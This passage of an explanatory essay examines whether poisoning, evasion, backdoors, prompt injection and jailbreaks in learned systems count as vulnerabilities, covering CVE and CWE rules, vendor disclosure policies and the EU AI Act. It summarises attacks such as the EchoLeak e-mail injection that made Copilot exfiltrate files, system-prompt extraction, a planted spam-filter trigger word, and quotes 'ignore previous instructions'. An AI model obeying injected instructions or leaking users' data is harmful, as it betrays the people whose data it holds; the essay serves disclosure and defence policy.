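NVIDIA relies on the CVE Program's definition instead, but cites only the part about harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The full definition, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), also includes CERT/CC's wording about violating an explicit or implicit security policy. The definition already included this wording before NVIDIA's article, as the Eclipse Foundation quoted it when explaining the program's 2024 rules. Under the current rules, the organisations that assign identifiers should do so "whether or not a Fix is available". Fixes matter mainly for deciding how many identifiers to assign, because two problems that developers can fix independently should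 get separate ones.

A stronger, practical objection is that many organisations require their staff to fix every vulnerability that has a CVE identifier within a reasonable time. If the vulnerability is in gradient descent, staff can only add defences around their models, and the entry stays open indefinitely. Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to list the problem in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, partly for this reason and partly because nobody owns gradient descent. Spring and colleagues left the question open. Both sides accept that there is a weakness, but they disagree about which catalogue should list it.

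CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Lohn and Hoffman's report, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of fixes. It calls many learned systems "inherently vulnerable" and compares them to old versions of Windows that no longer receive updates. It expects users to take on more of the responsibility when vendors can't secure their products, and wants disclosures to inform users as well as vendors. If CSET is right, a warning may be most useful when no patch exists.

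### What an application can control

NVIDIA's advice to control access works well when an attack needs something the application can withhold, such as the scores that Proofpoint's product wrote into e-mail headers. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes an issue in the product, Proofpoint Email Protection, rather than in a model, which is how NVIDIA thinks such problems should be handled.

Filtering inputs is harder, because an application can block bad inputs only if it can recognise them. To block reworded spam, the provider would need another component to distinguish spam from genuine mail, which is the model's original task. The provider also cannot stop strangers from sending mail to the filter, because people expect to receive mail from strangers.

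*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar problem with prompt injection. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" helps little, because an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways.

David C's article, though not a reply to NVIDIA, shows what the database comparison leaves out. Web developers deserve the blame for SQL injection because they have a reliable remedy and fail to use it, but developers of applications built on language models have no equivalent remedy.

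David C largely agrees with NVIDIA, though, about what developers should do. Developers should use ordinary code to restrict the system's actions, for instance by giving a model that reads a stranger's e-mail no more privileges than the stranger has. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. Developers who ignore this advice and give the model access to everything have made a design mistake of their own, and NVIDIA is right to blame the application in that case.

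### What the exception for backdoors concedes

NVIDIA makes an exception for backdoors, even though a model with a planted backdoor also applies its parameters as trained. Applying parameters as trained therefore can't be enough to show that a model has no vulnerability. The exception must rest on the compromise being reproducible and specific to one set of parameters.

Some accidental weaknesses fit this description too. The film-review classifier usually turned negative when someone added the word "tomatoes". Nobody had planted that trigger, but anyone with a copy of the model could reproduce it. A company that wanted to install the classifier would need to know about the trigger, whatever its origin. NVIDIA has reason to treat a planted backdoor as more urgent, since somebody already knows about it and probably means to use it, but that doesn't show that the accidental trigger is harmless.

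### Unwritten security policies

The argument for calling these effects vulnerabilities is based on what the attacker achieves. If a spammer can get mail into inboxes that the provider meant to protect, the system lets someone violate its security policy. That is enough to meet CERT/CC's definition, whether the cause is a missing length check, a planted word or a badly chosen weight. Security teams already accept that a misconfigured server can be vulnerable even though its code is sound. However, the argument requires a security policy, and operators often have no written policy for their models.

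Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. Suppose the provider accepts up to 1% of spam reaching the inbox, and the filter normally misses 8,000 of a million spam messages a day, or 0.8%. A spammer finds a wording that gets through and sends 50,000 copies. The filter now misses 58,000 of 1,050,000 messages, or 5.5%, which violates the policy. With only 1,000 copies, the rate would have been 0.9%, within the limit.

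It would be strange if the same filter were vulnerable in one case and not in the other. One answer is that a vulnerability only has to allow a violation, so the filter was vulnerable before the spammer sent anything. By that definition, any filter with a single repeatable mistake is vulnerable, because a spammer could always send more copies of the misclassified message.

Without a policy, any error that an opponent can provoke might count as a vulnerability. Nobody would report a vulnerability because a chess player lured a program into a bad move. But critics could turn every such error into one by inventing an implicit policy afterwards, such as that nobody may fool the program on purpose. A sensible limit is to count only policies that the operator would have recognised before the attack. The provider would surely have agreed that one spammer must not decide what reaches everyone's inbox,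 but it probably wouldn't have promised to catch every scam.

### A label that fits every model

Calling every model vulnerable doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Spring and colleagues tried to rate the weakness of gradient descent on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs to 10. CVSS scores are based on a reasonable worst case, and since some models trained with gradient descent steer cars, the result was 10.0. A car's lane detection and a small company's spam filter would both get this score. Spring and colleagues doubted that it was reasonable.

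Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap* that virtually all models have potential vulnerabilities, so there is no need to collect reports saying so. They argue that reports should instead record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, because defenders can't test a model on every possible input and need to know where to look. The drawback is that nothing can be reported until someone is attacked or stages an attack.

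A report can also be more useful if it concerns a particular model and a particular attack. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from two widely available image-recognition models. A security guard's employer who reads about the shirt could have people enforce a dress code, or switch to infrared cameras, which an attacker could fool only with a pattern of heat. Someone who reads that gradient descent is insecure learns much less about what to do. So calling these effects vulnerabilities can produce useful warnings, but mainly about attacks specific enough to suggest a response.

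### A wider category of flaws

Some researchers want a category that includes these effects without requiring proof that they are vulnerabilities. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Their category also covers bias and other problems that involve no attacker.

A spam filter illustrates which vulnerability reports would be worthwhile. Users expect the filter to make mistakes, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of such reports may lead only to new training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way around the filter.

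Under their proposal, the vendor publishes a model card that states what the model is for and which known problems the vendor can't or won't solve within a year. The card should include measurable targets where possible, such as a malware detector missing no more than 10% of malicious files. Someone who finds a flaw submits sample inputs and outputs, and the vendor checks them against the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor won't show the reporter.

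The card supplies the written policy that the vulnerability view often lacks, but the vendor writes that policy. In one of the proposal's sample statements, prompt injection is out of scope for a language model without protections. A vendor could exclude every inconvenient attack this way, or write so little that nothing counts as a violation. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by making flaws reportable in any use that has become common enough, even if the vendor never intended it. The panel can also recommend publishing a harmful problem that remains out of scope.

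The process was untested when the paper proposed it. On AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page, Cattell says this is the main reason the paper leaves out the drawbacks of the process. The paper does mention some obstacles, including the lack of a standard for model cards, and announces a trial at the hacker conference DEF CON.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. It defines a flaw almost as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, but the explicit or implicit policy may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. This definition doesn't leave the standard to the vendor, who can't avoid reports by writing a narrow card. But it brings back the problem of deciding which unwritten policies count, and Longpre and colleagues admit that others may dispute their choices.

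They are mainly concerned with getting reports to the right people. Their survey of 12 reporting systems found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and developers rarely seemed to share reports with competitors. A researcher whose attack works on five companies' models therefore has to report it five times.

FLARE-AI is a single form with six required fields. Early questions cover whether the problem has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The form can send the finished report to several developers and databases at once, which suits weaknesses that many models share, since these are awkward to record under one product's name.

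Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, and they reduce the risk by not storing reports centrally. They also expect small developers to have more trouble than large ones connecting to the system. With such a broad category, the reporter no longer needs to settle whether a flaw is a vulnerability, but a security team with a hundred reports must still decide which ones to read first.

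Bieringer and colleagues doubt that systems for reporting AI harms in general can serve security. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scheme, for instance, has 29 fields about harmful events and none about the attacker's abilities. FLARE-AI partly addresses this objection by including a question about bad intent. Bieringer and colleagues are equally sceptical about adapting ordinary vulnerability reporting, because companies keep their models secret and each crafted input could count as a separate incident.

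### The spam filter under both views

NVIDIA doesn't discuss spam filters, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the premises of each view.

| Attack | Normal-operation view | Vulnerability view | Point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by break-in | The data store is vulnerable; the backdoored filter may qualify too | The data store and the backdoored filter are vulnerable | Very little |
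| Poisoning by public posting | A supply-chain problem; a backdoored filter may qualify | The training process is vulnerable, and so is the resulting filter | Whether the policy forbids this much influence by strangers |
| False "not spam" reports | The application is at fault if it lacks ordinary limits | The application is vulnerable, perhaps even with limits | Whether the risk left after ordinary defences counts |
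| Reworded spam | The model works normally | The filter is vulnerable if the method works reliably | Whether training or purpose sets the standard |

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to add "quorvex" messages to the provider's training data. Both sides would say that the provider failed to protect the data. Changing the password keeps the intruder out, but the filter still passes spam containing "quorvex" until the provider removes the backdoor. If the provider has sold copies of the filter, its customers need to know which versions are affected, and NVIDIA's exception allows an identifier for this purpose. The CVE rules also allow one for products modified to contain a backdoor.

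An attacker can produce the same filter without a break-in by sending the same examples as ordinary mail. NVIDIA's exception concerns malicious training examples, however they got into the training data, so this filter could qualify too. The exception fits less well for the attack with ordinary business words, which plants no trigger and makes the filter mark genuine mail as spam.

The two views differ more about the training process. NVIDIA would treat the poisoned mail as a supply-chain problem and check where the data came from. On the vulnerability view, the training process is itself vulnerable if it gives a stranger this much control and the provider's policy forbids such control. The policy can't forbid all influence, since the provider chose to learn from strangers' mail, but it could forbid one sender from making the filter useless for everyone else.

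With false reports, people on either side can blame an application that doesn't limit how many reports each account can file. Once the provider adds a limit, someone who takes the normal-operation view could reasonably say that the provider has done enough. On a strict reading of CERT/CC's definition, though, the filter is still vulnerable to a spammer who buys enough accounts. Under the CVE rules, a brute-force flood of traffic shouldn't count as a vulnerability by itself, but a failure to use common defences may. The same compromise would work for false reports.

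If the provider tolerates some missed spam, a single reworded message that gets past the filter violates no policy, so there is no vulnerability on either view. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" also doesn't normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

The main disagreement is about a method that works almost every time, such as a fixed block of text that gets nearly any scam into the inbox. People who call this normal operation argue that the method only shows how the trained parameters respond to that text. Others call it a vulnerability because it lets anyone defeat the provider's purpose in installing the filter. Further tests of the filter wouldn't settle this, because both sides expect the same scores for the same messages but disagree about whether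 to judge the filter by its parameters or by its purpose.

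## How vulnerability databases and vendors classify reports

People who handle vulnerability reports have to give each report about a learned system a public identifier, send it to another department or close it, even though the two sides haven't agreed on how to define a vulnerability.

### A vulnerability note about gradient descent

On 19 March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published VU#425163, a note about neural networks trained by gradient descent. Its analysts called these networks' susceptibility to crafted inputs "a vulnerability in the algorithm". They wrote that an attacker who can interact with such a network can always fool it, and that this took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time in known cases. In their examples, an attacker chooses what a speech recogniser transcribes, or passes for someone else by wearing specially made glasses.

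The CERT/CC note lists no vendors, unlike a typical vulnerability note, which identifies the product versions customers should replace. CERT/CC did not notify any vendors either, because the note does not describe a particular instance of the problem. A list would have been hard to compile anyway, since vendors seldom disclose which learning algorithms they use. The analysts left the severity fields blank and knew of no specific practical solution. They warned that cleaning up the input before classifying it, or hiding the gradient, stops working once the attacker knows about it.

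The note has a number from CERT/CC's own series and no CVE identifier. CERT/CC can use that series for problems outside the CVE Program, so publishing the note didn't commit anyone else to CERT/CC's view.

### An identifier for the algorithm

Three of the note's four authors also wrote the paper by Spring and colleagues, which describes what would happen at each stage of vulnerability handling if the problem had received a CVE identifier.

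Discovery would hardly change, because the researchers who had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014 would now count as vulnerability researchers. Intake would be harder because analysts would need to understand machine learning. Spring and colleagues thought a specialised response team could help, as such teams already do for industrial control systems.

Spring and colleagues doubted their own severity score of 10.0. To score a vulnerability on the CVSS scale, an analyst answers eight questions about it. Spring and colleagues answered that an attacker can reach some learned systems over a network, can automate the attack, needs no account and no help from a user, and can affect whatever machine the model controls. They rated the harm to integrity and availability as high and the harm to confidentiality as none. Answering the questions requires knowing what the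 product is for, which nobody can know about an algorithm.

Coordination normally means telling the vendor about a flaw before the public, so that the vendor can prepare a fix. Gradient descent has no owner to tell, and there is no list of products that use it. Machine-learning researchers also tend to publish attacks without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues expected the two customs to conflict as soon as somebody posted an attack on a widely used product and it received an identifier overnight. They expected the researchers who had discovered the weakness to wonder why a problem known for years now needed an identifier.

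The last stage, response, depends heavily on automatic scans. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that version, report CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an update. But it can't detect whether a product contains a network trained by gradient descent. Staff would have to record that by hand, often without the vendor's help, so they might never match the identifier to any deployed system. Even if they did, there would be no update to install.

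They could still decide that the system wasn't worth the risk, or give it fewer permissions. Spring and colleagues considered this the best available response until researchers found better fixes. But an identifier also creates obligations. When US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry needs a CVE identifier. An identifier for gradient descent would therefore give agencies an instruction they couldn't carry out.

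### An identifier for each model

Spring and colleagues then tried assigning identifiers to trained models, using the example of the T-shirt that hides its wearer from two image-recognition models. A trained model looks much more like a product than an algorithm does, because it is a file with a version and people may use it for years. One of the two models, YOLOv2, had been available since 2016.

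The difficulty is keeping track of copies. The other model, Faster R-CNN, was released in one programming language and then in another, and other people rebuilt it in several machine-learning frameworks. Some versions are similar enough to share an identifier, but someone would have to test whether the shirt fools each version and the models derived from it.

Every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner defended it. If databases assigned identifiers for this weakness, every released model would have at least one open identifier, probably with a severity above 9.0. Researchers might think this reflected badly on their models and stop sharing them. They might also consider a warning pointless when nobody could say what to change.

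The CVE catalogue itself could have handled the extra entries, since Spring and colleagues estimated that models would add at most several hundred identifiers a year, when the CVE Program was issuing about 20,000. They also noted that medical device makers had once been just as unfamiliar with vulnerability reports, and had gradually built working relationships with security teams, partly under pressure from regulators.

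One possible precedent is CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition login, which Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave few details, but it seems to have repaired this vulnerability by changing what a model had learned.

### What has changed in the CVE rules

In 2020 the CVE Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability. It left most decisions to the roughly 120 organisations that could assign identifiers, many of them vendors, and gave them three tests. If a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, everyone had to treat it as one. If the issue violated the product's security policy, assigners should treat it as one. If it only had a negative impact, assigners could choose whether to treat it as one.

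The CVE Program's current rules do define a vulnerability, and the definition favours the vulnerability view because it shares CERT/CC's wording about security policies. The rules also contain the exception for imperfect detection, which the three tests of 2020 lacked. For evasion, this exception probably matters more than the definition, because many targets, such as spam filters and malware detectors, are imperfect detectors.

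The exception doesn't cover a detection technique that is fundamentally ineffective. A gradient-trained network might count as one, since CERT/CC holds that a determined attacker can always fool it. But a filter that sorts 97% of ordinary mail correctly is clearly effective to some degree. An assigner could reasonably decide either way about whether the exception applies to a fixed block of text that gets nearly every scam past the filter.

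Vendors often assign the identifiers for flaws in their own products. OpenAI does so under a policy dated 20 November 2025, which covers technical security flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). The policy applies to flaws that outsiders report, so a weakness that OpenAI's own security staff find in their normal work need not appear in the public list.

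But a vendor's refusal isn't final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for January 2026 describe a case in which a vendor and another assigner disagreed about whether a reported issue was a vulnerability. MITRE, which helps run the program, put the two in contact, and the other assigner later published a record. The minutes don't identify the product, so it may not have involved AI. If a vendor rejected a report about a model, the person who submitted it could take the same route.

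Some records remain permanently disputed. At a meeting in October 2025, some of the program's board members wanted a group representing several perspectives to settle such cases. Others preferred to include both opinions in the record and let readers decide based on how they use the product. The second approach would suit many learned systems, since the same image classifier may sort holiday photos for one customer and steer a vehicle for another.

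The CVE Program has also written guidance for a pilot with frontier AI companies. Under it, the companies should not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach a flaw only in installations that are unsupported or have no meaningful real-world security relevance. CERT/CC's analysts had a similar worry about gradient descent, because attackers can't reach every model trained with it. Outside that exception, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should receive an identifier, however low its severity.

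### The working group's survey and playbook

The CVE Program has tried to write guidance specific to AI since 2024. A few informal meetings grew, and in August of that year board members asked for a charter and a formal vote on a working group, according to notes from the CVE Program (2024).

By January 2025 the group had surveyed its members on when they would assign an identifier in specific cases. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" but give no figures. So even people who handle CVE records and had volunteered to work on AI disagreed about what belonged in the catalogue. Part of the disagreement may have been over terminology, because people who say "the AI" is vulnerable could mean the model, system, architecture or parameters. The group went on to define such terms.

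A working draft of the guidance was circulating by May. In October the group showed the board a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report the group's view that most problems come from the applications built on AI models, not the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though the group's wording allows for exceptions.

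The playbook concentrated on prompt injection and faulty deserialization, in which loading a model file can run code that an attacker hid in it. Both are easy cases for the view that the fault lies in applications. Loading a file unsafely is an ordinary software bug, and an injected instruction does little harm unless an application has given the model the means to do harm. The minutes don't mention poisoned training data or evasion, where it is much harder to blame the application.

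Board members asked for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The program doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software had meanwhile created a more urgent problem. More than 700 people registered for a public forum on these tools that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026. Participants described rising numbers of reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and workloads they could hardly sustain. It would be a bad time to add hundreds of entries for flaws that nobody can fix. One speaker, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable, said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. This distinction also applies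 to learned systems, and if employers and regulators observed it, an identifier without a fix would cause less trouble.

### Weakness types and the records filed under them

CERT/CC analysts who disliked assigning an identifier to gradient descent preferred an entry in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. In 2020, CWE had only one entry on attacks of this kind, CWE-1039. Spring and colleagues concluded that at least ten entries were missing, because a taxonomy by Microsoft and Harvard researchers listed 11 ways to deliberately make a learning system fail.

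CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning or another automatic mechanism to recognise things such as images or sounds, but don't properly handle inputs altered to make the mechanism recognise the wrong thing. The definition places the weakness in the product and doesn't specify how the product should handle such inputs, so a vendor could correct the weakness with a better model or with a check outside the model.

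GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* includes two records that show how differently assigners use this entry. Cisco filed one in 2023 for Snort, software that inspects network traffic for attacks. An attacker could use crafted traffic to bypass the inspection and deliver a malicious file. Cisco attributed this to a flaw in the module that handles FTP, a file-transfer protocol, and the record doesn't mention a learned model.

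Cisco gave this flaw a CVSS score of 5.8. It agreed with Spring and colleagues on how easy the attack is and whether it can spread to other components. Cisco could apply CVSS normally because the record concerned particular security products rather than an algorithm that might also steer a car. It could therefore rate the harm to integrity as low and the harm to availability as none.

The other record, from April 2025, concerns Windows Hello, which lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. Microsoft described the problem in almost the same words as CWE-1039, said that it let an unauthorised attacker impersonate someone at the machine, and listed the affected Windows versions. Microsoft thus treated evasion as a vulnerability, apparently without difficulty. Like Face ID, Windows Hello controls access to a device. Its security policy hardly needs writing down, because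 everyone agrees that a stranger mustn't be able to sign in, whereas people expect a spam filter to let some spam through.

The Proofpoint record, CVE-2019-20634, also involves a learned model, but the flaw was that the product exposed the model's scores in e-mail headers. An assigner could accept that report without deciding whether the model was vulnerable to carefully chosen words.

A newer entry, CWE-1427, covers prompt injection. The security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024. It applies to products that build prompts from outside data so that the language model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. This wording suggests a flaw in the application's design, although the entry also lists training that doesn't account for malicious inputs as a possible origin. The entry advises assigners to consider a different one for jailbreaking, or when the mistake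 was trusting a third party's content.

*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities in early December 2026. One, published on 25 November, affects Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted programming environment. An attacker could plant text that Kiro's AI agent would repeat to the user, and Kiro's faulty handling of that text could then let the attacker run commands in the user's environment. Amazon scored the vulnerability 8.8 on one version of the CVSS scale and 7.5 on a newer one.

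According to the record, the attack works in combination with particular models, and five are given as examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The choice of model therefore affected whether customers were exposed, but the identifier applies only to Kiro Web. This is consistent with the draft playbook, and in this case it served customers well, since Amazon could correct Kiro's handling of text without waiting for the models' developers to retrain them. Amazon made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and the identifier served only as a public record that the flaw had existed.

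Another of the 32 records describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets a user run code with administrator privileges. It has no visible connection with language models, so the label is presumably wrong. The number of records under a CWE entry is therefore only a rough guide to how common the weakness is.

### Counting AI-related records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified the records afresh instead of relying on these labels. He built a system of AI agents, in which some propose a classification and others criticise it, and used it to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: records unrelated to AI, traditional flaws in the software supply chain of AI products, and records that involve attacks on the AI itself. The system then matched the last group to the categories of the NIST taxonomy.

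About 2,000 of the records (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these, or 1.05% of all records, described traditional flaws in the supply chain. The other 670 or so, 0.52% of all records, described attacks on the AI itself. Most of the increase in attack records began in 2024, and some of the NIST categories still had few records.

These numbers count only what assigners have accepted. They don't measure how often attacks occur or how many reports vendors have rejected. If most assigners regard evasion as normal operation, it will be rare in the catalogue even if it is common in practice. The classification also depends on short descriptions, which may not reveal whether a learned model was involved. Maugeri recommended adding the full text of vendors' advisories. Because the share is so small, modest errors matter. If the system had wrongly classified one in 400 of the unrelated records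 as attacks on AI, those errors would account for about half of the 670.

### What vendors accept

Vendors' policies give some information about the reports that never become CVE records. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, bug-bounty platforms and the web for any way to report a vulnerability.

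Of the companies studied, 96 (36%) had no apparent channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% ran bug-bounty programs, which pay for valid reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies, including about half of those that provide models. Among companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% had no reporting channel.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had a policy that didn't mention AI, but the company had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Only seven companies explicitly refused all reports about AI. One of them, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

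Where policies did name particular problems, Piao and colleagues counted how often they were in or out of scope:

| Problem named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
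| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

On these figures, vendors that take a position on data poisoning and adversarial examples usually treat them as vulnerabilities. But the counts are tiny. If one company moved adversarial examples out of scope, the share of policies accepting them would fall from 80% to 60%. Only five of the 264 companies mentioned adversarial examples, so about 98% had no stated position on evasion under that name. Companies that write detailed policies are also mostly large, with experienced security teams, so their choices may not be typical.

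Policies most readily covered reports that described a problem by the harm it does, such as exposing another customer's data. A security team can judge such a report without deciding whether the model malfunctioned. The name of a technique is less informative, because "prompt injection" may refer to an attack that steals the contents of a mailbox or to one that only changes a chatbot's speaking style.

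Seven vendors justified an exclusion by saying that the behaviour was expected from the model. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is the plainest form of the normal-operation view, but more vendors (eight) cited a lack of demonstrable impact. Five said that the results couldn't be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said that they had no way to patch the problem. These reasons mostly concern what chatbots say, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies would do about a poisoned classifier, which their policies rarely exclude.

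The largest developers had different policies on jailbreaking when Piao and colleagues finished collecting them in August 2025. Google excluded jailbreaks from its security rewards because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's behaviour aren't standalone flaws "that can be fixed directly", and sent reports of them to a separate channel that paid nothing. Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. All three companies knew that jailbreaks existed and had no complete fix, so they differed in what they wanted to learn from outsiders.

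Microsoft had changed its rules on AI more often than any other company in the study, mainly to refine its rewards. It published a separate severity table for AI systems and described adversarial perturbation as an input that makes a model produce a repeatable but "highly unexpected output". This definition depends on what people expect of the model, even though the model computes the output as trained.

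Google kept a separate program for what it called abuse risks, which it described as "often inherent to product features". It therefore accepted, and could reward, reports about behaviour it regarded as part of how the product works. Separate channels let a company act on a report without conceding that its product has a vulnerability. They may also send reports to different people. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive traditional reports and data scientists receive reports about AI.

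Judging by what they pay, vendors don't seem to value AI reports as a class less than traditional ones. Of 33 programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for traditional flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaws.

### Two decisions about Copilot

Microsoft treated EchoLeak, an attack on its AI assistant Copilot, as a security vulnerability. In the attack, which the company Aim Security made public in June 2025, an outsider sent an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later used that e-mail to answer a question from its recipient, the instructions could make it send information from the recipient's files and messages to the outsider. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the service, and the flaw received the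 identifier CVE-2025-32711.

John Russell, a security engineer, reported several other problems. He had got Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developers give it, and to accept forbidden file types by encoding the files as text. He had also run commands inside Copilot's isolated working environment. Microsoft confirmed in January 2026 that it had declined the reports, explaining that a report can be out of scope if the attack crosses no security boundary or affects only the requesting user's environment.

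EchoLeak gave one person access to another person's data, whereas Microsoft judged that Russell's attacks gave a user nothing that mattered to anyone else. Google excluded jailbreaks for much the same reason. EchoLeak and Russell's findings both involved prompt injection, so the technique can't explain why they were classified differently. Neither company's test depends on whether the model applied its parameters as trained, which it did in every one of these cases.

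Other assigners are less strict. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck gave an identifier to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product by OpsTree. Logged-in users could get its chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. VulnCheck reasoned that the prompt would help attackers write better injections, and scored the flaw at 5.3, or medium severity, on the newer CVSS scale. Another company treats revealing the system prompt in its own product as out of scope.

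Microsoft's test would also explain why the policies in the study accepted data poisoning more readily than jailbreaking. Jailbreaking a chatbot gives the attacker a forbidden answer, while poisoning a shared spam filter changes which messages everyone else receives. Spam reworded to evade a filter also meets the test, because it reaches another person's inbox. An assigner who wanted to refuse it an identifier would have to rely on the CVE rules' exception for imperfect detection.

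## What the law counts as a vulnerability, a defect or an attack

Microsoft could decline John Russell's reports about Copilot because it writes its own disclosure policy. A company has less choice when a statute defines "vulnerability". If a flaw meets the European Union's definition, the manufacturer may have to repair the product and report attacks on it within 24 hours. If the product injures someone, a court may have to apply a separate test to decide whether it was defective. Computer crime law determines whether the attacker committed a crime, and the main US statute is older than these attacks.

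### The attacks named in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 names both data poisoning and model evasion. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities" must address, where appropriate, manipulated training data (data poisoning), manipulated pre-trained components (model poisoning) and inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion). The article also lists confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

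Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that these attacks exploit the default properties of a properly functioning model and don't stem directly from coding errors. This is close to NVIDIA's description of normal operation, but the Act uses the term "vulnerabilities". A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, therefore couldn't avoid its obligations under Article 15 by showing that its model applied its parameters as trained.

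The Act doesn't define "vulnerability", so Nolte and colleagues propose a test for whether one is AI-specific, which is whether replacing the learned model with hand-written rules would remove it. In the spam filter, the replacement would remove the "quorvex" backdoor but not the memory error. The test works less well for evasion, since spammers can also reword messages to get past hand-written rules.

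Article 15 wouldn't normally apply to a spam filter, because it covers only high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, and systems that pose a significant risk in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants would normally qualify. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55.

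An applicant who hides text in a CV to raise its rank is arguably an "unauthorised" third party, even though the employer invited people to send CVs. Attackers usually submit adversarial examples through the ordinary interface, so naming these attacks in the Act would achieve little if permission to submit an input were also permission to manipulate the result.

The provider could stop this trick without changing the model, by passing it only the text that a human reader would see. That may be enough, because the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, according to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a European Commission report on the draft law. NVIDIA also wants the defences in the application. Nolte and colleagues, however, read the final law as requiring providers to assess each component, including the model, before they assess the whole system.

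### What "where appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 sets no minimum score for resisting attacks. According to Nolte and colleagues, the appropriate level of resistance depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some risk to remain. They note that providers must make systems "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors, but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest this lower standard reflects how little control a provider has over attackers.

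Providers must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and adversarial training often reduces accuracy. The provider of the ranking program might argue that this training would make the program too inaccurate. A regulator might accept this argument if recruiters read every CV, but not if the program rejects applicants automatically.

Article 15 has a rule about feedback loops, in which the biased outputs of a system that keeps learning influence its later inputs. False "not spam" reports fit better under data poisoning, because they come from outsiders rather than from the system's own output.

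Technical standards are meant to make these duties more precise. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards, including one on cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. The standards were still late in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Without a cybersecurity standard, providers have no official measure of how much resistance to poisoning or evasion is enough.

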